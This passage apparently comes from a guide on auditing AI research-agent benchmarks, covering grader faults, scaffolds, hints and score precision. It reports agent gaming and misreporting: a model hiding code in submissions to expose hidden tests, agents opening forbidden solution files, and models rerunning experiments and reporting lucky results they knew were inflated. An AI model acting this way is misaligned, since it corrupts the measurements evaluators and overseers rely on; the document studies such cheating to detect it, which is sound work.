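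3. Optionally, a language model reads the code and judges whether the training is real. The benchmark invalidates a submission if the model is more than 70% confident that it is not.
4. After the run, a language model goes through the whole record, including commands, files and logs, and passes or fails the run.

Each published gaming rate is the share of runs that this final audit flagged. Modular is a general-purpose scaffold adapted from METR's, and ARG is the search-based scaffold that Moukpe and colleagues built.

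| Model and time limit | Runs per scaffold | Modular | ARG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, six hours | 192 | 33.3% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, 12 hours | 96 | 47.9% | 0% |
| GPT-5, six hours | 192 | 10.9% | 0% |
| GPT-5, 12 hours | 96 | 9.4% | 0% |

Moukpe and colleagues caution against concluding that longer runs encourage Claude to cheat or that ARG prevents it. Claude's Modular runs averaged only 1.2 hours with the six-hour limit and 1.6 hours with the 12-hour limit, so most of them probably made little use of the extra time. The team also did not test which features of ARG might make a difference.

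The bigger problem is that Moukpe and colleagues did not measure how often their checks are wrong. If the checks never missed a case, zero flags in 576 ARG runs would put the true gaming rate below about 0.5% with 95% confidence. But ARG may also produce violations that are harder to detect.

False alarms could matter just as much. Suppose agents cheat in 100 of 1,000 runs, and the checks catch 80 of those but also flag 5% of the 900 honest runs. The reported cheating rate would be 12.5%, close to the true 10%, but 45 of the 125 flagged runs (36%) would be honest.

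The check flagged none of the ARG runs, which is some evidence that it doesn't often reject honest work. False alarms may be more likely in the Modular runs, because an agent that gives up early can leave placeholder code and no saved model, which looks much like gaming even if the agent wasn't trying to deceive anyone.

#### A legitimate solution that the rules might reject

One DeltaML-Bench task is to forecast hourly readings from electricity transformers 336 hours ahead. An agent could reasonably try a linear model, which predicts each future value as a weighted sum of past ones. If the model uses the last 336 readings, it has 336 × 336 = 112,896 weights. The agent can use least squares, a standard statistical method, to calculate the best weights directly instead of training the model in small steps.

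At four bytes per weight, the saved model takes up about 0.45 megabytes, while the benchmark's minimum sizes range from 1 to 50 megabytes. The solution has no training batches to log and no gradual fall in the loss. The final audit also checks for gradient updates, the small steps of ordinary training, and the solution has none. It could therefore fail several checks even if it made better forecasts than the baseline.

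Another task starts from SparseTSF, a forecasting method whose models can have fewer than 1,000 parameters. Unless that task has its own size limit, even the unmodified model might be too small to pass. The word search could also flag legitimate work, because "dummy variable" is the standard statistical term for a column of zeros and ones that represents a category.

Designers can find many such errors by running each unmodified baseline through the checks, since any flag would be a false alarm. They should also read a random sample of runs, including some with no flags. If they read 60 unflagged runs and found no gaming, they could be about 95% confident that it occurs in fewer than 5% of the unflagged runs.

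Reviewers also need a way to record results that are neither honest successes nor gaming. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) calls these unearned passes. In one case, an agent wrote tests but put them in the wrong file, which the auditors attributed to a mismatch between the task and its grader. Including such cases in a single "gaming rate" would overstate how often agents cheat.

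*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) avoids most of these judgements by planting the shortcut. It adds off-limits solution and test files to 89 command-line tasks and records whether agents open them, so every flag is a real violation, at least when the instruction clearly forbids opening the files. The method detects only planted shortcuts, so its rates are a lower bound. A research benchmark could combine this method with broader checks like those in DeltaML-Bench, which cover more kinds of gaming but produce less certain flags.

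## Finding faulty tasks before and after release

A faulty task can make the scores wrong even if no agent takes a shortcut. A *false failure* is a correct solution that the grader rejects, and a *false pass* is a wrong solution that it accepts. These errors can cancel out in an average, so a plausible overall score is poor evidence that the tasks are sound.

### What causes each error

False failures often come from requirements that appear in the tests but not in the instruction. In 2024, OpenAI assigned three engineers to review each of 1,699 SWE-bench problems and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review of 138 of these problems that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4%. In 35.5% of the 138,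 the tests accepted only one implementation, and in 18.8% they checked for features that the description didn't mention.

One of these tasks is to make a diagram-drawing tool read Python's type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the description, so a solution that does the same job under another name crashes as soon as the tests start. Another task describes one bug in a mathematical function, but its tests come from a code change that fixed three. Models often fixed the bug described and failed because of the other two.

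False passes usually come from weak tests. KernelBench tests GPU programs on random numbers but never varies the shape of the arrays or their layout in memory. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) estimates that this raised the measured success rate by 31 percentage points. *Veritas* (2026) tested graders by damaging correct solutions. On 36 of 106 tasks in DeepSWE, the reference patch still got full marks with one block of changes removed. The instruction may not have required some of those blocks, so a person should review them before tightening the tests.

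The errors an audit finds depend on which tasks and attempts it examines. OpenAI started from tasks that a strong model kept failing, so it mostly found false failures. *Veritas* looked for mistakes in both directions, and of the 158 findings that survived its checks in one audit, 91 made the grader too lenient and 29 made it too strict. Designers who read only failed attempts will mostly find errors that made scores too low.

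The logs of agents' attempts often help to identify the fault:

| Fault | Usual effect | What the logs look like |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden requirement | False failure | Several agents do everything the instruction asks and fail the same test |
| Pass range too narrow | False failure | The method is right, and the result misses by a rounding error |
| Broken environment | False failure | Every agent stops at the same download or missing library |
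| Weak tests | False pass | An agent passes although part of the experiment is missing |
| Exposed answer | False pass | The agent opens a results file and never runs the experiment |
| Wrong reference solution | Both | Capable agents agree with each other but not with the reference |

Bercovich also treats agreement on a wrong answer as a reason to inspect the task, along with a large shift in pass rate after a tiny change to the task. Neither sign proves that the task is faulty. In RExBench's task about impossible languages, for example, agents running on two different models misused the same library and fell back on the same original data, but the task was not at fault.

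*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) recommends that when an agent leaves something out, reviewers check whether the instruction specified the missing part or only the tests require it. Suspicious successes need the same check. GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter name that the description did not specify, and the model recalled it from a project's release notes.

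### How CORE-Bench went from 42% to 95%

In each of CORE-Bench's 45 hardest tasks, the agent must get a paper's released code working and answer one or more questions about the output, such as what the p-value is in one part of a figure. The designers ran each task three times by hand and accepted any numerical answer within a 95% prediction interval calculated from the three results.

This interval fails when the code always gives the same result. The three runs then have a standard deviation of zero, so the interval shrinks to a single number. An agent using a newer version of a library might get a result that differs in the twelfth decimal place, and the grader would reject it.

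Claude Opus 4.5 exposed these problems in late 2025. The scores are from the official leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*, and the task counts follow from them:

| Claude Opus 4.5 | Tasks passed | Score |
|---|---|---|
| In CORE-Agent, the designers' scaffold | 19 of 45 | 42.2% |
| In Claude Code, Anthropic's scaffold | 35 of 45 | 77.8% |
| In Claude Code, after corrections by hand | 42 of 44 | 95.5% |

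The researcher Nicholas Carlini submitted the Claude Code run and pointed out several grading errors. The benchmark's team spent three days checking the results and announced them in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. The first jump, of 16 tasks, came entirely from the scaffold, and the team was unsure why it was so large. The second came from regrading after the team found nine faulty tasks. They read the agent's answers to eight of them, marked them all correct and removed the ninth task.

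These numbers also suggest a false pass. The Claude Code run had ten failures. If eight were actually correct answers and the other two were real mistakes, the removed task must have been among the 35 passes. Its code downloads a dataset from a web address that no longer works, so the agent could not have reproduced the result as intended. It may have guessed the answer or found it in a file.

#### What was wrong with the tasks

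The announcement gives three causes for the nine faults: tiny numerical differences in results that never vary, questions with more than one valid reading, and the dead link. It doesn't say how many of the eight regraded tasks had each of the first two problems. Nadgir and colleagues later audited all 45 tasks and found errors in 15:

| Fault | Tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer key | 1 | The question asks for the highest value on an axis, and the key gives the lowest |
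| Unclear question | 3 | The question asks for the best accuracy on a test dataset without saying which one |
| Grading error | 7 | A text file gives the full number and a figure gives a rounded one, but the grader accepts only the rounded one |
| Unsolvable task | 4 | The data is no longer online, or the result changes from run to run |

Several questions had more than one right answer. One asked for a p-value when the output contained three, and another asked for the colour of a line that had different colours in two plots. The corrected grader accepts any valid answer, allows small numerical differences, and accepts an unrounded number when the answer key contains a rounded one.

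One faulty task passed the designers' original check because three runs of its code gave the same answer. The task asks which line in a plot is highest at a certain point. Several agents later failed it without making any visible mistake, so Nadgir and colleagues ran the code twice more and found that the answer varied. Three runs are too few to rule out such variation. If a program gives one answer 80% of the time and another 20% of the time, three runs will agree 52% of the time (0.8³ + 0.2³).

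Nadgir and colleagues also read the logs of successful attempts and found the 20 tasks with shortcuts there. In one, an agent could name the blue line in a plot without running anything, because the plotting library assigns colours in a fixed order. For each attempt, they judged from the log whether the agent had reproduced the work properly and whether its final calculation was right, then compared these judgements with the grade. If the agent had done both correctly but was graded as failing, they corrected the question or the grader. If it had passed with a wrong calculation, they considered removing the task. They left a task alone if the agent had run only the code it needed and calculated the answer properly, which seems fair for a benchmark that asks about specific results.

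These faults were hard to see earlier because the best agents scored only about 20% when the benchmark came out. One of the most common causes of failure was a software conflict that the agent could not resolve, so it never produced an answer that the grader could mark incorrectly. A single audit may also miss faulty tasks. For a companion set of tasks in other fields, Nadgir and colleagues began with 30 tasks, removed 12, edited eight and added six. Further runs then led them to remove five of the resulting 24.

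The corrected 95% is a good estimate of what Opus 4.5 could do on these tasks, apart from any shortcuts it took. The leaderboard lists a hand-corrected score only for this run, so the 95% is not directly comparable with the other scores. A correction to a grader should apply to every agent, including those whose scores it lowers.

### Using hints to test whether tasks are solvable

When most attempts fail, designers need to know whether the tasks are hard or impossible. Edwards and colleagues tested this on RExBench by giving agents hints at two levels. Location hints name the function or file to edit, or say where to find a piece of information. Step-by-step hints add an outline of the reference solution. Each agent attempted each of the 12 tasks five times at each level, and these are the results for four models in the OpenHands scaffold:

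| Model | No hints | Location hints | Step-by-step hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 42% | 62% | 50% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 33% | 43% | 43% |
| GPT-5 | 27% | 37% | 43% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27% | 40% | 35% |

Location hints helped all four models, so part of the difficulty was finding the right place in unfamiliar code. Claude 4.5 Opus succeeded 37 times with location hints and 30 times with step-by-step hints. Five of those seven lost successes come from one task, Entity Tracking, in which the agent has to take an existing test of how well language models keep track of objects and run it on a model that can also process images. Without hints, all five attempts at this task crashed. With location hints, all five succeeded, and with step-by-step hints, all five ran but gave the wrong result. On the other 11 tasks, the success rates were nearly the same, at 58% with location hints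 and 55% with step-by-step hints.

The step-by-step hint for Entity Tracking probably has a problem of its own. RExBench tested 14 agents (seven models, each in two scaffolds), and ten of them solved the task at least once with location hints. Eight of those ten did worse with the step-by-step hint, and none did better. Claude 3.7 Sonnet in OpenHands succeeded five times out of five with the step-by-step hint, so the hint is not simply wrong. It may leave out a detail that only some agents supply.

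More detailed hints can also make an agent fail by pushing it towards a solution it finds harder. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the Othello task every time with no hints or with location hints, but never with step-by-step hints. The step-by-step hints told it to use a helper function, which it could not use correctly, whereas with less guidance it had written the same logic itself. Claude 4 Sonnet used the helper function without trouble, so Edwards and colleagues conclude that the hint was sound and that models differ in which solutions they can carry out. Designers who use hints to test a task should therefore try both location hints and step-by-step hints, and check the hints as carefully as the instruction.

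#### Tasks that nobody solves

Two of the RExBench tasks went unsolved by every agent at every hint level, in 210 attempts at each. In Reasoning or Reciting, where the agent has to repeat a paper's experiments with another language model, 53 attempts ran to the end and all gave wrong results. In VariErr-NLI, where the agent has to train a model to sort annotations, only 12 attempts ran at all.

The experts' working solutions show that both experiments can be done, though not that the instructions are sufficient. The agents' failures don't show that either task is impossible. The 210 attempts are weaker evidence than 210 independent attempts would be, because all the agents read the same text and may have misread it in the same way.

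For Reasoning or Reciting, the next step would be to compare the 53 wrong results. If many of them agree, the instruction or the reference solution may be at fault, and if they differ, the agents probably made separate mistakes. For VariErr-NLI, it would be better to start with the crash messages. The most direct test for both is to ask a person who has never seen the solution to do the task. Two people independently completed each task in *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of computer use, before its release.

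If an agent solves a task even once without cheating, the task is solvable. On the corrected CORE-Bench, Opus 4.5 did not score above 90% in any one scaffold, but it solved every task in at least one of the three scaffolds that Nadgir and colleagues tried.

### Programs that run but give wrong results

When a program runs but gives a wrong result, the cause is especially hard to diagnose, because a mistake by the agent and a fault in the task can look the same. Edwards and colleagues report six such cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in OpenHands and 24 for Claude 4 Sonnet.

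The task-by-task results show about a twofold increase in attempts that ran but gave wrong results, compared with fourfold in the published counts. Without hints, 27 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 60 attempts ran, of which 16 were correct and 11 were wrong. For Claude 4 Sonnet, 41 ran, of which 20 were correct and 21 were wrong. The published counts may cover a different set of runs.

The results for Claude 4.5 Opus on the instruction-tuning task list three successes in five attempts but no attempts that ran, which is impossible because a submission has to run to pass. If those three ran, at least 45 of the model's 60 attempts across all tasks did, and at least 20 of those gave wrong results. The gap between the share of attempts that ran and the share that were correct is then at least 33 percentage points instead of the published 28, so it hardly changed from Claude 4 Sonnet's 35. Benchmark designers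 should add a simple automatic check for impossible combinations like this one.

Edwards and colleagues closely reviewed the two best agents and rated 16 of the 24 errors as easy to fix. Four others needed several local changes, and four needed a broader revision. Errors in the program's logic were about twice as common as wrong values, such as an incorrect path or setting.

To make such mistakes easier to find, Edwards and colleagues suggest checking intermediate steps, though these checks take a lot of work to write. In the WinoDict task, for instance, before any language model runs, a script could check that the three new datasets contain real words from the right frequency groups. If the datasets were correct but the final result was wrong, the reviewer could start with the evaluation code.

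### Checklists and large audits

The Agentic Benchmark Checklist (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) separates two requirements. *Task validity* means an agent can succeed if and only if it has the ability the benchmark is meant to measure, so a task with a leaked answer fails this requirement. *Outcome validity* means the grader's result matches whether the agent actually succeeded, which a weak test can't ensure.

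Of ten popular benchmarks assessed with the checklist, seven had problems with task validity, seven had problems with outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in how they reported results. In τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks, because the right response to an impossible request was to leave the database unchanged. In OSWorld, changes to websites had broken 13 of the 46 tasks that use the Chrome browser.

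For research tasks, the most useful checklist items are probably a frozen environment, verified answers, an automatic reference solution and a review of odd results in trial runs. Easy tasks that agents fail may be impossible, and agents that pass only the difficult tasks may be using shortcuts. A checklist can prompt designers to run these trials but can't replace them. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) applied the checklist to a benchmark that starts from published machine-learning baselines. Its trial runs on unmodified repositories exposed shortcuts, which the designers then closed.

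Reading a task finds different faults from running agents on it. Dan and colleagues had a language model compare each SWE-Bench Pro instruction with its tests and reference patch, and a human auditor reviewed the model's findings. This flagged 161 of the 731 tasks. They then ran four agents on every task. Examining the failures flagged 54 tasks, including 39 that reading had missed. One reason, according to *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026), is that a tolerance may look reasonable until a correct program produces its output in a different order.

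OpenAI audited SWE-Bench Pro in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks. Agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken, while a panel of five engineers per task judged 249 broken. The agents and engineers differed most on weak tests, which the engineers named as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents in 4.1%. Designers who use agents for auditing should therefore have people check the tests for missing cases.

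OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken, whereas Dan and colleagues repaired or removed 66%. Part of this gap is probably due to different standards, since a task can be worth repairing but still usable. OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified but withdrew that recommendation after the audit.

#### What happens to old scores

Corrections can change the conclusions people draw from a benchmark. METR (2026) revised the tasks it uses to estimate models' *time horizons*. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human takes, that the model can complete with 50% probability. Version 1.1 removed 15 of the original 170 tasks, updated 53 and added 73, for a total of 228. Forty of the updates changed the task's definition, and the other 13 changed only its estimated human time. METR usually removed or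 updated tasks because their descriptions were confusing, their scoring had errors or they were easy to game.

METR repaired faulty tasks, but it also added many tasks and changed the software that runs them, so the repairs alone did not cause the changes in its estimates. GPT-5's estimated time horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, and that of one early version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. The estimated doubling time of time horizons since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days. The new estimates mostly stayed within the old, wide margins of error.

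METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models, partly because some were no longer available. Designers of benchmarks that collect patches can avoid some of this problem by saving every patch and grading it again after they correct the tests or the pass range. If they correct a task's instructions, they still need new attempts.

### A review procedure

The following order puts the cheaper checks first, so that designers don't spend money on agent runs for a task that its own reference solution can't pass.

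1. **Run the reference solution** several times in a fresh environment, with the same limits on time, memory and disk space that agents will have. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) treats reliable success here as a minimum requirement.
2. **Submit work that should fail**, including an empty patch, the unmodified repository and the reference patch with one important change removed. Any pass means that the tests are too weak.
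3. **Submit correct work that looks different**, such as unrounded numbers, reordered output or a solution with different function names. Any failure means that the grader is too strict or the instruction is incomplete.
4. **Trace every test back to the instruction.** A language model can do the first pass, but a person should confirm its findings and look for behaviour that no test covers.
5. **Give the task to someone who has not seen the solution**, and record every question that person has to ask.
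6. **Run several capable agents in more than one scaffold**, about five times each. Look first at tasks that all of them fail, tasks that all of them pass and tasks where weaker agents do better than stronger ones.
7. **Read the logs of failures and successes**, without knowing which model produced them. Start with failures whose code ran, and include a random sample of passes.
8. **Repair the task and repeat the first three steps**, because a change that admits one correct answer may also admit wrong ones.
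9. **Release the corrected tasks under a new version number**, with a list of the changes, and regrade all the saved submissions.
10. **Repeat the review when a much stronger agent appears** or when an outside dataset, website or library changes. Set the dates or score thresholds for these reviews in advance, so that a review doesn't happen only when someone is unhappy with a score.

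## Running agents and interpreting their scores

On the 48 tasks of DeltaML-Bench, GPT-5 beat the published baseline in 9.4% to 49.0% of its runs, depending on how Moukpe and colleagues ran it. A score describes a model in a particular scaffold, under particular limits, so two scores are comparable only if these conditions match.

### The scaffold

Moukpe and colleagues tested two models in two scaffolds, the general-purpose Modular and the search-based ARG, which explores several solutions and backtracks from poor ones. Each agent had four attempts per task of up to six hours each in one setting and two attempts of up to 12 hours each in the other.

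| | Success, 6-hour limit | Average hours used | Success, 12-hour limit | Average hours used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 in Modular | 9.4% | 4.2 | 15.6% | 6.2 |
| GPT-5 in ARG | 33.9% | 2.4 | 49.0% | 3.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 in Modular | 24.5% | 1.2 | 22.9% | 1.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 in ARG | 30.2% | 1.7 | 19.8% | 0.8 |

Newer models have replaced both, but the table still shows how much a scaffold can affect scores. With the six-hour limit, Claude scored 15 points higher than GPT-5 in Modular and about four points lower in ARG. A benchmark that used only one of these scaffolds would have been misleading about which model was better.

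ARG may also have had an advantage unrelated to its search method, because Moukpe and colleagues adjusted its limits on iterations, debugging and run time to suit the task. Claude Opus 4.5's score on CORE-Bench similarly rose from 42% to 78% when the model moved to a different scaffold.

Designers can give every model the same scaffold, which makes the comparison cleaner but may favour the models that suit it. Or they can run each model in its developer's own scaffold, as *FrontierCS 2* mostly does. This is closer to how people use the models, but it leaves unclear how much of a score is due to the model and how much to the scaffold. Settings can also differ between models. In *FrontierCS 2*, Claude Opus 5.5 ran at "max" reasoning effort and Gemini 4 Argon at "high", labels that mean different things for different companies' models.

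### Permission to run code

Because Edwards and colleagues disabled Python in RExBench, its scores measure how often an agent's first draft is correct.

In AutoExperiment, GPT-4o passed 35.3% of tasks when it could debug its code and 8.3% when it followed a fixed series of steps. Kim and colleagues found that debugging helped o3-mini, which reasons at length before it answers, much less, raising its score from 27.8% to 33.3%. Reasoning seems to have partly made up for the lack of debugging, since o3-mini passed only 8.3% when it followed the fixed steps without reasoning first.

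These effects are uncertain. Every percentage for the fixed setting is a multiple of 1/36, which suggests that Kim and colleagues used 36 tasks there instead of all 85. If so, o3-mini's gain amounts to two tasks.

The AutoExperiment results allow a rough guess at how much the ban lowered the scores of RExBench's agents. Of Claude 4 Sonnet's 60 attempts in the OpenHands scaffold, 20 were correct, 21 ran but gave wrong results, and 19 crashed. In AutoExperiment, about 27% of the runs whose first attempt crashed ended with correct code. At that rate, debugging would have led to correct code in about five of the 19 crashed attempts, raising the success rate from 33% to 42%. If debugging had stopped all 19 crashes, and the repaired programs had been correct as often as those that ran the first time, the rate would have been about 49%.

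Both estimates assume that debugging fixes only crashes. An agent that could see its results might also notice some silent errors, for example if the new experiment produced exactly the same numbers as the original paper. So RExBench probably understates what the same agents could do in an ordinary programming environment, and its scores are not comparable with those from benchmarks that allow debugging.

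### Time limits and repeated attempts

DeltaML-Bench tests agents under two time limits per attempt, with the number of attempts adjusted so that each task gets 24 hours in total. GPT-5 in ARG succeeded in 33.9% of runs under the shorter limit and 49.0% under the longer one, but the number of tasks on which it succeeded at least once fell from 30 to 27. Moukpe and colleagues point out that they changed the time limit and the number of attempts together, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of either.

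The number of attempts shouldn't affect the average success rate of a single run, but it strongly affects how many tasks an agent solves at least once. A fairer comparison would use two attempts per task at both time limits. GPT-5 succeeded in 65 of its 192 six-hour runs, solving 30 tasks at least once in four attempts. Depending on how those successes were distributed among the tasks, two of the four attempts chosen at random would have solved between 21 and 26 tasks on average, compared with 27 for the two 12-hour attempts. The extra attempts therefore explain why GPT-5 solved more tasks under the shorter limit.

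It is less clear that extra time explains the higher success rate. GPT-5's runs in ARG lasted 2.4 hours on average with the six-hour limit and 3.4 hours with the 12-hour limit, so many ended long before either limit. A few long runs may have made the difference, or GPT-5 may have planned more ambitious experiments because it knew it had 12 hours. Claude's runs in ARG became shorter when the limit doubled, and its success rate fell by ten points. Designers could learn more by also scoring the best solution each 12-hour run had found by the six-hour mark, although an agent with 12 hours may pace itself differently from the start.

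Kim and colleagues measured the effect of repeated attempts. With one function missing, GPT-4o's success rate rose from 35.3% for a single attempt to 48.2% for the best of five, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rose from 31.8% to 42.2%. If GPT-4o had an independent 35.3% chance on every attempt at every task, it would have solved 89% of the tasks within five attempts (1 − 0.647⁵). It solved far fewer, which means it mostly failed the same tasks repeatedly.

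Best-of-five scoring also requires a way to tell which attempt is right. Kim and colleagues used the true grader to choose, but when the model had to pick from its own answers, it captured only part of the gain. This is a problem for new experiments, which have no answer key. Best-of-five is more realistic when a researcher can check the result easily, such as when the goal is a faster program with the same output.

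### Cost, refusals and cheating

The ranking of agents can also depend on their spending limit. *FrontierCS 2* estimates how each agent would have scored under different cost limits by counting any run unfinished at the limit as a failure. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash led at the smallest budgets and Claude Opus 5.5 at the largest, although DeepSeek's lead depends on how the designers priced its use. GPT-6.1 Sol passed fewer tasks than GPT-6 Astra but cost much less per run. These estimates may underrate expensive agents, because an agent told about a small budget could have submitted earlier.

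Designers also have to decide how to count runs that end unusually. Gemini 4 Argon's provider refused two of the model's 48 runs before the model had made a final submission, and *FrontierCS 2* counted both as failures. This could have lowered the model's pass rate by up to about four percentage points. Counting refusals as failures is reasonable for someone choosing an agent to use, but a refusal is little evidence of whether the model could have done the task.

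Cheating can have a larger effect on scores. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same scaffold. In one case, the model hid code in its trial submissions to reveal the hidden tests. METR reported that the measured time horizon depended heavily on how it treated runs with cheating. For example, suppose an agent passes 50 of 100 attempts but cheats in 15 of those 50. Its success rate is 50% if cheating counts as success, 35% if it counts as failure, and 41% if the designers drop those runs (35 of 85). Dropping them assumes that, without cheating, the agent would have done as well on those tasks as on the others, which is doubtful if it cheats mainly when it is stuck.

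### How precise a score is

In October 2026, *FrontierCS 2* reported results for 12 agents, each run once per task. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 28 of 48 tasks, or 58%, and every other agent passed fewer than half. All 12 agents failed the same 16 tasks. If those tasks all turned out to be impossible, removing them would raise Claude Opus 5.5's score to 28 of 32, or 88%, so it would be worth checking whether they can be solved.

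For a pass rate *p* on *n* tasks, the usual 95% margin is

1.96 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*) / *n*)

With *p* = 0.583 and *n* = 48, the margin is 14 percentage points, giving a range of 44% to 72%. An agent that passed 22 tasks (46%) would have about the same margin. If the two agents had worked on separate sets of tasks, the margin on the difference would be about 20 points, well above the observed gap of 12.5 points. With one run per task, the benchmark cannot rank agents with close scores.

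The formula treats the 48 tasks as a random sample of similar tasks, so it includes uncertainty from both the choice of tasks and the variation between runs. Someone interested only in these 48 tasks faces less uncertainty, but one run per task is not enough to estimate how much less. The formula may slightly understate the uncertainty because some tasks are related. For example, three of them come from the same software library.

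#### More runs or more tasks

DeltaML-Bench gives some idea of how the two kinds of luck compare. From the published totals, GPT-5 in ARG succeeded twice on 20 tasks, once on seven and never on 21 when it had two 12-hour attempts. The two attempts usually agreed, so most of the variation comes from differences between tasks:

| Design | 95% margin |
|---|---|
| 48 tasks, one run each | ±14 points |
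| 48 tasks, two runs each | ±13 points |
| 48 tasks, unlimited runs | ±12 points |
| 96 tasks, one run each | ±10 points |

If other benchmarks follow the same pattern, designers who can double the number of runs should use the extra runs for new tasks. Repeated runs are still useful for finding faulty tasks and for telling whether an agent solves a task reliably or got lucky once.

#### Paired comparison

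Agents in the same benchmark attempt the same tasks, and a comparison can make use of this. Tasks that both agents pass or both fail say nothing about which agent is better. If the agents were equally good, each remaining task would be like a coin toss. The following invented example has two agents that pass 28 and 22 of 48 tasks, as before:

| | The agents pass similar tasks | The agents pass different tasks |
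|---|---|---|
| Both pass | 22 | 14 |
| Only A passes | 6 | 14 |
| Only B passes | 0 | 8 |
| Neither passes | 20 | 12 |
| 95% margin on the 12.5-point gap | ±9 points | ±19 points |
| Chance of so uneven a split between equal agents | 3% | 29% |

The scores are the same in both columns, but only the first gives good evidence that A is better. Pairing helps when agents tend to succeed on the same tasks, because the difficulty of each task then cancels out, but it makes almost no difference when their strengths are unrelated. Designers should publish results for each task, because readers can't do this calculation without them.

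Moukpe and colleagues compared their two scaffolds on the same 48 tasks, repeatedly resampling the tasks and recalculating the average difference. GPT-5's gain from ARG was consistent at both time limits. ARG's effect on Claude's success rate was small and changed direction between the two limits.

Even paired comparisons can mislead if someone makes enough of them. Twelve agents form 66 pairs, so if all 12 were equally good, a test with a 5% false-positive rate would still find about three "significant" differences on average.

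### From a score to research ability

A precise score on these tasks could still be a poor measure of an agent's ability to do research. One argument for taking the scores seriously is that researchers spend much of their time changing code and running experiments, so an agent that does this well is useful even if someone else chooses the experiments.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in METR's November report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the capabilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. The report updated METR's estimates of time horizons, which had been doubling about every four months, and added much longer and more open-ended tasks. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

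The trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the horizons to allow for uncertainty in how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But if the human times were all too high or all too low by as much as two people usually differ, the horizons would be off by a factor of 2.3, and a horizon estimated at ten hours could really be anywhere from about four to 23 hours.

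Some evidence also suggests that these skills speed up real research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on unusually close access to the company. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR concluded capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate (plausible range 1.3 to three times), and that AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot properly check the estimate.

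#### What the agents did with an open question

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from the shadow evaluations by Kirgis and colleagues, in which agents did all the engineering but the original authors rejected both of their papers. The agents understood the questions, and the directions they proposed were close to those the authors had taken. Their problems came afterwards:

- They tested their ideas on small datasets that they had selected by hand or generated, then presented the weak negative results as substantial findings.
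- Both gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed direction again.
- Both left more than half of their $3,000 budget for model use unspent, although they could see how much remained and the instructions encouraged them to use it.
- AI reviewers raised many of the faults that the authors later found, and never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats.
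- They ignored explicit instructions, including the limit on the paper's length.

An agent could make few of the first four mistakes in a RExBench task, because the instruction specifies the dataset, the comparison and when the work is finished. An agent could therefore get a perfect score on RExBench and still make all four when it has to make those choices itself. The unspent budgets suggest that a longer time limit alone would not have made these projects succeed.

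*InnovationEval*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, is closer to an ordinary benchmark because it has a numerical target. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes its first results. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a training technique that would beat a strong baseline. Their techniques were compared with SDPO, a recent method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper or had internet access.

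Judged generously, GPT-5.6 Sol's technique achieved 35% of SDPO's gain over the baseline. But it made training much slower, and some of the gain came from changes outside the scope of the task. With equal training time and only the permitted changes, it achieved 15%, and even that seemed to come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs and reported lucky results, although their logs show that they had predicted this would inflate their scores. A single final test on unseen data, like the one in the May version of *FML-bench*, would have removed most of the inflation.

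#### Engineering and judgement

These two studies seem to disagree about engineering. Kirgis and colleagues found that agents could do all of the engineering, while Owen and Bye conclude that carrying out ideas is still a bottleneck. Owen and Bye base this on newer models, which did not match SDPO's result even when they knew the method. GPT-6 Astra came closest by rebuilding part of SDPO, apparently from memory. Claude Fable 5.1 started to implement SDPO but abandoned it after several experiments gave negative results.

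The disagreement may be mostly about which parts of research count as engineering. Getting an experiment to run is a programming problem, but when a method that ought to work gives a bad result, a researcher has to decide whether the idea is wrong, the code has a mistake or the test was too small. Fable 5.1 probably made that decision badly, since it gave up on a method that had worked for its inventors. Most benchmarks with a reference solution don't require this decision, because their instructions specify which experiment to run.

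METR's November report also included tasks that depend on judgement. According to Newsroom America, models designed new evaluations of AI in one task, and METR's staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

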